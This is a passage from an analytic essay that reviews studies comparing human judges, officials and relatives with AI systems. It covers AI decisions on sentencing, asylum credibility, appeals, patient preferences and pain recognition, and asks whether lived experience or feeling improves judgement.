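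For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues held three-hour workshops in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States to discuss stroke diagnosis, hiring, credit and law enforcement. The participants saw AI as good at mechanical tasks but largely incapable of morally complex judgements, and they valued being able to work around formal criteria, which the researchers call "negotiability". For *In AI We Trust?* (2019), Ashoori and Weisz asked 320 people online to rate one process for planning a customer's meals and one for setting a prison sentence. People trusted a process more if the AI model was open to inspection and they could learn how its developers had trained and tested it.

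These studies are now mainly of historical interest, as a record of what people thought of the machines they could picture at the time. The participants imagined a rigid system that would not respond to arguments, whereas people today can argue with a language model and sometimes change its answer.

"Having Your Day in Robot Court" (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reported two experiments in which ordinary people rated human judges as fairer than AI judges. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret, and in some circumstances participants considered a robot court no less fair than a human one. Their preference for humans came more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the judge had understood the litigant's point of view. This is a difficulty for the sixth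 position, because the participants seem to have wanted a human largely to get a better decision.

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 589 Americans about a hundred uses and treatments of AI. Each person rated twelve of them from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), so each one received about seventy ratings. Participants also ticked which of five descriptions applied to each one, including the three shown here.

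| Use of AI | Average rating | Risky | Reduces accountability | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 72% | 46% |
| Judge in small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 67% | 50% |
| Robot carer for an elderly parent | 2.82 | 68% | 43% | 55% |
| Eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 60% | 20% |
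| Traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 | 55% | 52% | 25% |

Only six of the hundred items scored lower than sentencing, and one of those was letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear bombs. The items are not perfectly comparable, because the one on sentencing ruled out human review and the one on asylum did not, and the robot carer would wash and talk to the parent but not choose where she lives. Still, people clearly minded a machine's decision much more when it could put someone in prison than when it could fine a driver.

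The five descriptions together predicted about 91 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. None is about respect, and someone who felt that a machine's sentence would be an insult might have ticked "unnatural" or "reduces accountability". So we cannot tell from the ratings whether people objected for Susienka's reason or because they expected mistakes. People with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting (a correlation of 0.22), but Eriksson and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so we don't know whether using AI made people like it more or whether people who already liked it used it more.

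Other researchers have kept the words the same and changed only the supposed author. In the nine studies reported in "Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy" (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues showed more than 6,000 participants sympathetic AI-written replies and told some of them that a human had written the replies. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed this. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which makes sense because "I feel for you" may be false if the writer feels nothing. The mother might likewise hear the same sentence of mercy differently if she learned that no one had decided to be merciful.

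A preference does not create a right by itself. A patient who does not want a black surgeon has no claim to a white one, however many other patients agree with him. But preferences count for more in judging whether an act is disrespectful, because that depends partly on how people understand it. Turning one's back on a guest is an insult where people take it as one. If nearly everyone in a country regards being sentenced by a machine as contemptuous, a government that knows this and uses the machine anyway treats defendants with some contempt.

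People's understanding can change, and not all polls favour humans. Susienka mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of the Europeans asked said they would support replacing some of their legislators with AI. She takes this as a reason to ask how people came to trust each other so little. She may be right, but then she can't treat a poll that favours humans as settling the matter. The participants in these surveys were also mostly imagining somebody else's trial. A man whom three officials disbelieved because of his voice might prefer a program that reads only the transcript.

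## Whether having suffered makes people better judges of suffering

A man whom three officials have disbelieved might hope that the fourth was once a refugee herself. Most people would expect her to understand him better, and those who think that only a being that can feel understands suffering have a reason to expect this too. Critics of empathy would expect her to favor him whether or not he was telling the truth. Researchers have tested several of these claims about how people behave, though often indirectly.

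"Better" can mean three things here. The former refugee might be more *accurate*, believing truthful applicants and disbelieving dishonest ones more often than her colleagues do. She might be more *lenient* and grant more claims. Or she might be more *compassionate* and feel more moved by the applicants' stories. An officer who granted every claim would be lenient but wrong about every dishonest applicant, and one who was moved by every story might still refuse most claims. Researchers have mostly measured leniency and compassion, because they seldom know which judgments are correct.

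### Present pain and remembered pain

Judging whether an interrogation method is torture partly means judging how much it hurts. In four experiments reported in *What Constitutes Torture?* (2011), Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein had some people judge a method while feeling a mild version of the pain it causes, and others judge it while comfortable. Those in pain were more likely to call the method torture or unethical. This could mean that comfortable people underestimate the pain, that people in pain overestimate it, or both. The fourth experiment addressed this question.

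Psychologists describe a "hot-cold empathy gap", in which people who are calm, fed or rested underestimate how strongly fear, hunger or exhaustion affects behaviour. An asylum officer in a warm office may therefore underrate what a freezing cell does to a prisoner. Having once spent a night in such a cell may not help her much. Similarly, a divorced man can remember that the year of his divorce was the worst of his life, but he cannot bring the feeling back at will.

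To learn how past pain affects a judge, researchers need to study people who went through a hardship and came out of it, because comparing people in pain with people in comfort does not show this. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015) studied such people in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* and found that they were harder on people who failed to cope.

They began at an event near Chicago where people jump into icy water in March. They told 54 participants about Pat, who joined a team, waited in the cold in his swimming trunks and went home without jumping. Some participants, chosen at random, gave their reactions before their own jump, and the others did so in the week after. In a second experiment, 135 students rated an employee who became too tired to finish a memory test. Some students were in the middle of the same test, some had taken it a week earlier, and some had never taken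 it. In the third experiment, they asked 227 Americans about a man who cannot find work and starts selling drugs. In the fourth, they asked 323 people about a bullied pupil who either puts up with the bullying or attacks the bullies and other pupils nearby.

| Who they judged, and the scale | Had come through it | Had never been through it | Going through it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pat, who did not jump (compassion, 1–7) | 3.54 | 4.60 | not tested |
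| Employee who gave up on the test (competence, 0–100) | 41.9 | 47.4 | 54.3 |
| Unemployed man who sold drugs (compassion, 1–7) | 4.36 | 4.78 | 5.15 |
| Bullied pupil who turned violent (compassion, 1–7) | 4.89 | 5.43 | not tested |
| Bullied pupil who endured it (compassion, 1–7) | 5.98 | 5.68 | not tested |

People who had come through the hardship gave the lowest ratings to everyone who failed at it. But they were, if anything, warmer towards the pupil who coped. This fits older findings, such as one by Daniel Batson and colleagues (1996) that people who had had acne when younger felt more for an adolescent who had it. In another version, the pupil turned violent out of grief for a dead sibling, and having been bullied made no difference to how people judged him. Ruttan and colleagues concluded that people who have overcome something forget how hard it was and remember that they managed.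 In the third study, the formerly unemployed did think unemployment was easier to overcome than the others thought, and this accounted for some of their lack of compassion.

The results are less solid than they look in the table. In the second and third studies, the researchers compared people who had endured the hardship in the past with the other two groups combined, and much of the difference came from people who were still suffering. The gap between people who had been unemployed and people who never had was 0.42 on a seven-point scale. If the groups were roughly equal in size, neither that gap nor the corresponding one in the competence ratings would be statistically significant on its own. In the ice-water experiment, the people counted as never having endured the jump were waiting to make it, and their nerves may have made them kind to Pat. The bullying study has neither problem, but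 people who were bullied at school may differ from the rest in other ways. All the participants were reacting to short stories, and nobody's punishment depended on their judgments.

Still, the man who sells drugs because he cannot find work is in a similar position to the mother who carried them for a dealer. If her judge once raised a child alone on very little money and never broke the law, he may think that she could have done the same. Her lawyer might expect him to be more lenient. In a fifth study, 112 people read about the violent pupil and said which of two teachers he should go to for a lighter punishment. Ninety-nine chose the teacher who had overcome bullying, and people who had been bullied themselves were just as likely to choose that teacher. If the earlier results hold outside the laboratory, defendants who could pick their own judge would often pick the harsher one.

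None of this shows that the people who had already been through the hardship were mistaken. Perhaps icy water is easier to bear than it looks, and only those who have jumped in know it. Ruttan and colleagues answer that students in the middle of the memory test knew as much about it as those who had finished, and were kinder to the employee. But the students still taking the test were tired, which may have made it seem worse than it was.

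Troy Campbell and colleagues (2014) came closer to measuring accuracy. People who had heard the same joke several times became worse at predicting how funny a new listener would find it, because they did not allow for how much their own reactions had faded. An officer who has heard hundreds of accounts of beatings may likewise misjudge how a beating affects the person who suffered it.

### Judges with daughters

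To test whether a personal tie affects rulings, researchers need a tie that judges do not choose, because people choose friends who already agree with them. Parents usually cannot choose to have a girl, so Glynn and Sen (2015), in *Identifying Judicial Empathy*, compared American appeal judges who had the same number of children but different numbers of daughters. They examined the votes of 224 judges in 990 women's rights cases, mostly about discrimination at work, between 1996 and 2002. Judges with at least one daughter voted for the woman's side about 7 percentage points more often. Party made a bigger difference, as judges appointed by Republican presidents did so 15 to 17 points less often than Democratic appointees.

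A second or third daughter had no detectable further effect. Daughters also made no difference in a sample of about 3,000 cases on all subjects, which suggests that they had not made their parents more liberal in general. The effect appeared mainly among Republican men, although the difference between the parties was not statistically significant.

Glynn and Sen consider two explanations most likely. A father may learn from his daughter what women face at work, or he may want employers to treat women fairly because his daughter needs a job. They lean towards the first, because having a daughter had no clear effect on female judges, who would already know what women face, but that comparison included only 26 women. If they are right, the fathers became better informed, though a judge might learn the same things from a colleague or a good witness. If the second explanation is right, the fathers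 gained a personal stake, which the law tolerates because millions of other parents share it.

We can't tell from either explanation whether the fathers of daughters judged better. Suppose that 40 of every 100 women who bring such cases deserve to win. A judge with two sons votes for 33 women, 30 of whom deserve to win, so he makes 13 mistakes. A judge with a son and a daughter votes for 40. If the seven extra votes all go to women who deserve to win, the second judge makes six mistakes. If they all go to women who don't, the second judge makes 20. The voting record would be the same either way. In the economists' model, we can learn from votes that two judges have different biases, but not whose bias is closer to zero or how well either judge reads a case.

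Parents of sons are not necessarily neutral. A judge who has only ever heard his sons complain about work may side with employers too readily. Glynn and Sen compared the two kinds of parent with each other and had no unbiased judge as a baseline.

### Former defenders, prosecutors and police officers

Public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. Few have been to prison themselves, but they spend years with clients facing it. *How Judges' Professional Experience Impacts Case Outcomes* (Harris and Sen, 2024) examined 740,786 federal criminal charges from 2010 to 2019, handled by 1,381 judges. Because courts assign cases more or less at random, judges in the same district should receive similar defendants. Four in five charges led to a prison sentence. Judges who had been public defenders were up to 2.5 percentage points less likely to impose one, and former prosecutors were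 nearly 3 points more likely.

After trials, former defenders also gave sentences about 16 months shorter, partly because they gave fewer extremely long ones. After guilty pleas, their sentences were no shorter than other judges', perhaps because judges tend to accept what the lawyers have agreed. The mother pleaded guilty, so a former defender might be slightly more likely to keep her out of prison but would probably not give her a shorter term.

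These judges chose their earlier careers, and people who dislike prison may be more likely to become public defenders. Harris and Sen found that each additional year a judge had spent as a defender was associated with a slightly lower chance of a prison sentence. This could be because the work changes people, or because those who dislike prison most stay in the job longest.

A study of New York City judges complicates the idea that exposure to poor defendants makes judges lenient. *Judicial Professional Background and Pretrial Detention Outcomes* (2026) covers nearly 70,000 first court appearances. Former prosecutors and police officers were 3.9 percentage points more likely than other judges to order detention, and they set bail about 32 per cent higher. But judges who had worked as public defenders or in other legal services for the poor did not differ significantly from the rest. The length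 of a judge's career in law enforcement made no detectable difference either, which counts against the idea that the job gradually hardened them.

Resembling the defendant may matter in a narrower way. Cheng, Ri and Chengchen (2025), in *Judges' characteristics and sentencing in Hong Kong*, found that older judges gave harsher sentences in general but were more lenient towards older defendants. An old judge may understand what four years in prison means to a man of 75, or he may favour people like himself, and sentence lengths alone can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

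Judges also influence each other. In *Can Racial Diversity among Judges Affect Sentencing Outcomes?*, Allison Harris analyses about 20 years of felony cases from one large court system and argues that the make-up of the whole bench may do more to reduce disparities than any one judge's identity, even though each judge sentences alone. If so, a court might benefit from having a few judges who grew up poor, even if the others did not. That would partly answer the complaint that no single judge can have lived through everything defendants have.

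### The asylum lottery

Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag argue in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that the outcome of many American asylum cases depends mainly on which official a clerk assigns them to. Their best-known example is the immigration court in Miami, where one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another in the same building granted it to 88 per cent. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* (2016) reported that the differences between judges had grown, although the Attorney General had ordered officials to look into them in 2006.

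A difference in leniency this large, unlike most, proves that at least one judge is making many mistakes. Suppose each Miami judge hears 100 Colombians, the two groups have equally strong cases on average, and each case has a right answer. The strict judge grants asylum to five and the generous judge to 88. If only five in each group deserve asylum, the generous judge wrongly grants it to at least 83 people. If 88 deserve it, the strict judge wrongly refuses at least 83. For any number in between, the two judges together make at least 83 mistakes. But we can't tell from these figures which judge makes more of them.

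Some of the variation follows the judges' backgrounds. *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019) charts the figures from *Refugee Roulette*. Female judges granted asylum in 54 per cent of cases and male judges in 37 per cent, and female judges granted it more often than male judges with the same kind of previous job. Judges of both sexes granted asylum more often if they had worked for a non-governmental organisation, and less often if they had worked for the government, including its immigration service.

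The gap between women and men is smaller in the statistical model in the original study's appendix, for which Ecker et al. (2020), in *Gender bias in asylum adjudications*, report an odds ratio of 1.61 for female judges. At that ratio, if a man granted 37 per cent of claims, a woman would grant about 49 per cent, which suggests that other differences between the judges or their cases explain part of the raw gap. They write that a common explanation for the rest is that women are more likely to have faced discrimination and so find it easier to empathise with asylum seekers. That is possible, but testing it would require comparing women judges who had faced serious discrimination with those who had not, and the grant rates do not make that comparison.

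Hearing about suffering all day may also wear down a judge's concern. When Stuart Lustig and colleagues surveyed American immigration judges in 2007, the judges reported more burnout than other researchers had found among prison wardens or hospital doctors. Many also had symptoms of secondary trauma, which people can develop from listening to accounts of other people's traumas. The researchers did not compare these symptoms with the judges' decisions, so the survey cannot show that exhausted judges refuse more claims, but it does suggest that a judge who starts out very concerned may not stay that way. One guess is that a judge who was once a refugee may be at particular risk, because she regularly hears stories like her own.

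### Relatives and doctors

Even people who know a patient well often mispredict what treatment the patient would want. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and the people who would decide for them, mostly relatives, tried to predict their answers. The predictions were right about two-thirds of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the person for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. Many of the questions had only two possible answers, so random guesses on those would have been right half the time.

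This is direct evidence about accuracy, and it gives little support to the idea that closeness makes people better judges. But the relatives were predicting answers about situations such as coma and resuscitation, which families rarely discuss. The daughter of the 84-year-old woman may do better at predicting whether her mother would mind sharing a bathroom, which a stranger would not know. She may also do worse because, unlike a stranger, she is frightened about the gas and would sleep better if her mother were in a home.

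Doctors see a lot of illness and disability without necessarily living with either. Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues (2021) surveyed 714 American doctors, and about four in five thought that people with significant disabilities had a worse quality of life than other people. Disabled people generally rate their own lives higher than doctors rate them. A person is the authority on how good her own life seems to her, so here the people with lived experience do judge more accurately. But a doctor could correct most of his mistake by asking his patients.

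A woman who has used a wheelchair for twenty years can tell a newly injured man what his life may eventually be like. If Ruttan and colleagues are right, she may also have forgotten how bad the first months were, and may lose patience when he will not leave the house. Advanced dementia raises a different problem, because people do not recover from it and report what it was like. Nobody who decides for the 84-year-old woman can have lived through her condition, so a rule requiring such experience would leave her with no judge.

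### A study that would settle more

On this evidence, past suffering seems to raise or lower people's sympathy depending on whether the other person copes. Careers and family ties change decisions by a few percentage points, and closeness makes predictions only moderately accurate. That is too little to justify requiring judges to have suffered, or barring those who have. To learn more, researchers need to study decisions whose right answers eventually become known.

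Bail decisions could provide a partial test of whether experience makes people better judges. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that New York judges have to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court if released. Researchers could therefore compare how often judges who used to be defenders and judges who used to be prosecutors predict wrongly. Nobody learns what detained defendants would have done, but randomly assigning cases to judges helps, because lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have detained. Such a study still wouldn't show how well judges understand what a month in jail does to someone, because it would measure only how well they predict absconding.

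A study of care homes could test that kind of understanding more directly. Researchers could film interviews with old people who are about to move into a home permanently, and ask them six months later how they feel about living there. They could then show the films to people who once stayed in a home for a few weeks after an operation before returning to their own houses, to people who have a parent in a home, and to people with neither experience. Each viewer would predict the old person's later answer, say whether the move was a good idea and report how much the film had moved them. This would give separate measures of accuracy, leniency and compassion.

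The researchers could recruit patients waiting for such a stay and randomly assign half to be tested beforehand and half a few months after going home. This would reduce the problem that people with and without an experience differ in other ways. The researchers could also give some viewers written accounts by former residents. If those readers predicted as well as the former residents, testimony would be a good substitute for experience. If the former residents still predicted better, that would support the claim that people cannot convey in words everything they know about suffering.

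## How systems not known to feel perform at these judgements

If written accounts by former residents helped strangers to predict how old people would feel about a care home, a language model might do well at the same task. Its training data probably included many such accounts, but it has never lived in a care home, and nobody knows whether it feels anything. If it predicted as well as the former residents, that would show that predictive understanding of this kind does not require felt understanding, but not that the model cared about the old people or that anyone should let it choose their homes.

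Courts are an easier place to compare people with programs, because an appeal is already a bundle of documents that both can read.

### A war-crimes appeal with two defendants

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, ran the experiment that researchers later repeated with a language model. They gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The case depended on what counts as aiding and abetting war crimes, which the tribunal's statute punishes but does not define. The judges read the briefs, the agreed facts, the trial judgment and one earlier decision, then upheld or reversed the conviction and wrote short reasons.

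Each judge was randomly assigned one of two defendants, either a Croat who regretted what had happened and wanted reconciliation or a Serb nationalist full of hatred. Each was also randomly assigned an earlier decision that supported either the conviction or, weakly, the appeal. Neither man's attitude had any bearing on whether he was guilty. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 per cent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention what the defendant was like.

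Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that an AI judge's written opinion is not the real basis of its decision. These judges' opinions also seem to have left out part of the real basis for their decisions. He could answer that their stated reasons still had some influence, but it is hard to say how much, since the precedent made no measurable difference.

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 91 students at elite American law schools and got the opposite result. The students followed the precedent, and the defendant's character made little difference to their decisions.

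The finding about judges is less certain than it sounds, because only about 16 judges saw each defendant. In *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries, including the Americans. The gap between the two defendants shrank to nine percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about six times in a hundred. The precedent changed the results by five or six points, which chance could more easily explain. So sympathy probably influences judges somewhat, but perhaps much less than the first experiment suggested.

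The judges in the larger experiment also chose a prison sentence. The instructions explained the task with an example of 10, 25 or 40 years, picked at random, and judges who saw a higher number tended to give longer sentences. The effect was modest but statistically clearer than the effect of sympathy. When machines are compared with human judges, they are therefore compared with people whose judgements can be influenced by an arbitrary number.

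### The same appeal before a language model

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the appeal to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. As with the students, the precedent strongly affected its decisions and the defendant's character did not. They then tried various instructions to make it decide more like the human judges, but none worked.

The law said that the defendant's remorse was irrelevant to his guilt, and only the students and the program treated it that way. People who think that feeling distorts judgement can cite this result, but Posner doubts that ignoring the remorse is a merit. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in the 2026 lecture reported by the University of Chicago. He had also described an experiment about which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied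 the rules consistently and without error. He thinks this apparent strength may be a weakness, because judging has never been purely mechanical.

Posner's comparison with students is less damaging than he implies. Students lack the experience to sit as judges, but that doesn't make them wrong whenever they disagree with judges. If a student and a judge divide 58 by 7 and only the student gets it right, her age is no reason to prefer the judge's answer. Posner's argument also requires that the judges who responded to the defendant's character were right to count it. Posner and Saran leave this open. They think that whether the model was a better or a worse judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old questions about the nature of law.

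Posner's explanation of the models' behaviour is more persuasive. Developers train them on the "official story" of law, the reasons judges publish, and not on whatever else influenced the judges. Spamann and Klöhn's judges never mentioned the defendant's character in their reasons, so a model trained only on such opinions would learn that character does not matter.

We can learn little about mercy from the experiment, however, because the judges and the model were deciding whether a conviction should stand, and sympathy should not affect that decision. The mother who carried drugs has pleaded guilty, and the law allows the judge who sentences her to consider remorse and family circumstances. A judge who ignored her son would be leaving out part of what he is supposed to weigh, not following the law more strictly.

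Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested this sort of weighing more directly, using cases that set a legal rule against what seemed just in the circumstances. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People tended to compromise between law and justice. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the law. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed little. The models became somewhat less rigid when told to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do instead of deciding themselves, but they remained far more rigid than people.

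A court that used such a model would hand much of its discretion to whoever wrote the instructions. With one instruction the mother would get the usual sentence for a courier, and with another she would go home regardless of the guidelines. The hard part of her case is deciding how much her son's welfare should change the sentence, and the models did not do this. That is evidence against the models even for people who care only about results, if they think the right result is sometimes a compromise.

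Language models can judge as if swayed by sympathy. People tend to think better of someone's character merely because another person has wronged them, which psychologists call the virtuous victim effect. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found a larger effect in five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, than in people. The models were slightly less likely than people to let one good quality influence their other judgements, and were much less influenced by credentials. A model might therefore ignore a defendant's remorse in an appeal on a point of law and still judge a victim's character too favourably.

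Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models for judicial fairness by varying dozens of attributes in the cases, and found inconsistency and demographic bias. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Jurors* (2025) also concluded that models are not immune to bias, though they may decide more consistently than human jurors, and that they may read some facts of a case differently.

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released more capable ones. A newer model might balance law and circumstance well, or it might still fail to and only explain its failure better. Finding out would require repeating the experiments. The results for GPT-4o are weak evidence both for the claim that no machine could ever do this and for trusting its successors.

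### Sentences close to the average

The machines' advantage seems clearer in sentencing experiments. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), Gazal-Ayal, Elyoseph and Solomon gave two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence, to 123 retired judges and to versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. They prompted the models in several ways, including showing them examples and asking them to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences typically were.

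Gazal-Ayal and his colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, so they use the judges' average as a minimal standard. They argue that a model which beats the judges by that standard is closer to any plausible correct answer. This argument is stronger than it may look. Suppose the judges' sentences for one crime average eight years, with a standard deviation of three. If a model always answers "eight", its average squared error will be nine lower than the judges', wherever the right answer lies, because it makes any mistake they share but none of their individual ones.

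The model's advantage is less certain if it misses the judges' average of eight years. If it always answers "nine", it does better than the judges only when the right sentence is more than four years. If the right sentence is three years, the model's squared error is 36, while the judges' is 34 on average (25 from their shared harshness and 9 from their disagreements). Either way, as with Chiao's sentencing algorithm, comparing the model with the judges would not show that the judges are too harsh.

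An earlier pilot study, *Comparing AI and Human judges*, found a strong correlation between the sentences models predicted and those courts imposed. Correlation is an even weaker standard of correctness, since a model that predicted twice the actual sentence in every case would correlate perfectly with the courts.

Two cases also cannot show how well a model tells defendants apart. Someone who had memorised the usual sentence for each crime could come close to the average in both without reading the files. One way to test this is to add a six-year-old son to the mother's file and see whether her sentence changes, then see whether it changes again if his grandmother lives next door. *AI and the Law*, which describes Katz's research, lists this kind of sensitivity among five qualities that an evaluation should measure, along with accuracy, consistency, bias and persuasiveness.

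Volokh would find the sentencing results encouraging, but his test also requires the models' opinions to persuade a panel. A government that wants less variation between courtrooms has a reason to use the models to warn judges when a sentence is unusual. People who believe the mother is owed a sentence from a person who bears its weight have no reason to change their minds, because they never claimed that human sentences were more consistent.

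### Refugee claims

Asylum is harder to test, because there is no average judgement worth copying. Matt Dunn, Levent Sagun, Hale Şirin and Daniel Chen (2017) predicted the outcomes of American asylum cases with about 80 per cent accuracy on the day each case opened, using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality. Their program had no information about what anyone feared. Its accuracy reflected the asylum lottery, and a better program of the same kind would only predict that lottery more accurately.

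A useful test of credibility must compare the program's verdicts with the truth. Researchers can do this in the laboratory by telling some people to lie. People who then try to spot the liars are right only about 54 per cent of the time, according to a review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006). When David Markowitz and Timothy Levine (2025) gave a language model recordings of honest and dishonest people, it recognised about 86 per cent of the lies but only about 20 per cent of the true statements. The model more often judged people honest when they were talking about their friends.

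A program with those error rates would disbelieve most of the honest applicants in an asylum office. If 70 of every 100 applicants were telling the truth, it would catch about 26 of the 30 liars but disbelieve 56 of the 70 honest people. It would be right about 40 times in 100, while an official who believed everybody would be right 70 times. This is only an illustration, because the people in the recordings were not refugees and newer models may do better. But a high rate of detected lies isn't evidence that a program judges well unless we also know how many honest people it rejected.

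Laboratory lies are a poor substitute for asylum claims. A student who falsely denies cheating in a quiz has little to lose, and he has not told his story to four officials through an interpreter. Testing a program on real claims has the same problem as Volokh's witness test, because the few accounts that someone can later confirm may be unusual. So when we see an accuracy figure for refugee claims, we should first ask how anyone knew the right answers. If they were past decisions, the program learned to imitate officials. Such a figure is not a sound basis for letting a program decide whom to believe.

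Researchers can test for some kinds of mistake without knowing who is honest. They could adapt Spamann and Klöhn's method and give a model pairs of interviews that are identical except for one detail that should not count against the applicant. In one version he mentions the second night in the police station at once, and in the other only when the interviewer returns to it. If the model rates him as less truthful in the second version, it is penalising a delay that shame or trauma could explain. Giving the model only a transcript would not remove the problem, because a transcript also contains hesitations and gaps. A model that passed this test could still make other errors about who is truthful.

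### Predicting what a patient would want

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 that a *patient preference predictor* could help those who decide for a patient. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in various situations, and record facts such as each person's age, sex and religion. When a patient lost the capacity to decide, a computer would find what similar people tended to choose. The doctors and family would receive an estimate, for instance that 85 per cent of similar people would refuse the operation.

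Relatives correctly predict what treatment patients want only about two-thirds of the time, so even a crude rule might do as well. In a preliminary comparison from 2007, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested a rule that used no information about individual patients. It assumed that people want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that they will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise do not. The rule matched patients' answers in a little under four-fifths of the situations, about as often as their relatives did in the same situations.

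This is the clearest evidence in the dispute against the claim that only a being that can feel could predict what a suffering person wants. Its defenders can reply that the understanding came from the people surveyed, who imagined being ill and reported what they would want. The information did come from them, but if a formula can carry it to a decision, whoever applies the formula does not need to feel anything.

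Combining a rule's prediction with a relative's might be more accurate than relying on either alone. If each is right 78 per cent of the time about a choice between treatment and no treatment, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in about two-thirds of cases and be right in about 93 per cent of those. When they disagree, the two predictions together give no guidance, and the family should look for other evidence. In practice their mistakes are probably related, because both will tend to fail with patients who want something unusual, so 93 per cent is too optimistic.

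Those unusual patients are the main objection to the predictor. If a devout woman wants every possible treatment but most people her age in her town would refuse it, the predictor would say that she would refuse it too. Brian Earp and colleagues (2024), who include Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised version. A language model would be trained further on her own emails, messages, medical records and earlier decisions so that it would answer as she would have. Earp and colleagues argued that this was technically feasible and could respect her autonomy better than a prediction based on people like her. However, this was a proposal, and the accuracy of the older rule is not evidence that the new model would be accurate.

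One could measure how well models predict what people would want if they lost capacity by training them for people who still have it, hiding some of their answers, and comparing the predictions with those answers. The models should have to be more accurate than the people's spouses and children. Even a perfect model would not score 100 per cent, because people sometimes change their answers when asked again a year later. A model trained on a woman's emails may also learn how she presents herself to her friends. For example, she may have told them that she would rather die than go into a care home, without meaning it as an instruction.

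The case of the 84-year-old woman is harder than most of the choices in these studies. A model might be able to use her old letters to predict what she would have said ten years ago about leaving her house. But the letters will not show what she means when she sits in her own kitchen and asks to go home, because she had no reason to write about that while she was well. Under the best-interests test, a good prediction would be one piece of evidence, as her daughter's recollections are. It could also help keep her daughter's fear about the gas from swaying the decision, since the model would get no relief from her moving.

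### Reading pain in a face

People with advanced dementia often cannot say that they are in pain, and carers may mistake their pain for bad temper. PainChek, an Australian app, is designed to help carers recognise pain. A carer points a phone at the person's face for a few seconds, and the software checks for nine small facial movements associated with pain, such as a lowered brow. The carer then answers questions about the person's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and physical condition, and the app adds up the 42 items to give a score.

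Mustafa Atee and colleagues (2017) tested the app on 40 care-home residents with moderate to severe dementia and compared its scores with those from the Abbey Pain Scale, on which a carer rates signs such as groaning, grimacing and guarding part of the body. The scores had a correlation of about 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. That is impressive, but the Abbey scale also relies on what an observer notices, and its developers checked it against nurses' impressions of how much pain residents were in. If nurses regularly overlook a kind of pain that makes people go quiet, the scale may miss it too, and the app's scores could match the scale's perfectly even if both missed it.

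Researchers can partly escape this circle by testing the app on people with mild dementia, who can still say how much they hurt, and hoping that facial expressions mean the same thing later in the illness. They can also give a painkiller and see whether it lowers the score more than a placebo does. Neither method removes every doubt, because Parkinson's disease can make a face almost motionless, and someone terrified of being washed may grimace without being in pain.

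The camera also supplies only nine of the 42 items, and the carer supplies the other 33. The app's success is therefore partly due to a person who stopped for a few minutes and looked carefully. This fits the view that noticing depends on caring, although the app may also have led a hurried carer to notice things she would otherwise have missed. The nine facial items are a difficulty for the second position, because a phone that has never felt pain can detect a lowered brow as reliably as a person who has. The phone cannot judge how much the pain matters compared with the drowsiness that a stronger drug would cause, but the score was never meant to settle that.

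### Compassionate words

Language models can also sound as though they care. Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht (2025) reported four experiments in which 556 participants read people's descriptions of their experiences and replies from an AI model or a person. The participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line workers and of people the researchers had selected for writing good replies. They did so even when they knew which replies came from the AI, although other research has found that replies seem less empathic when labelled as coming from an AI.

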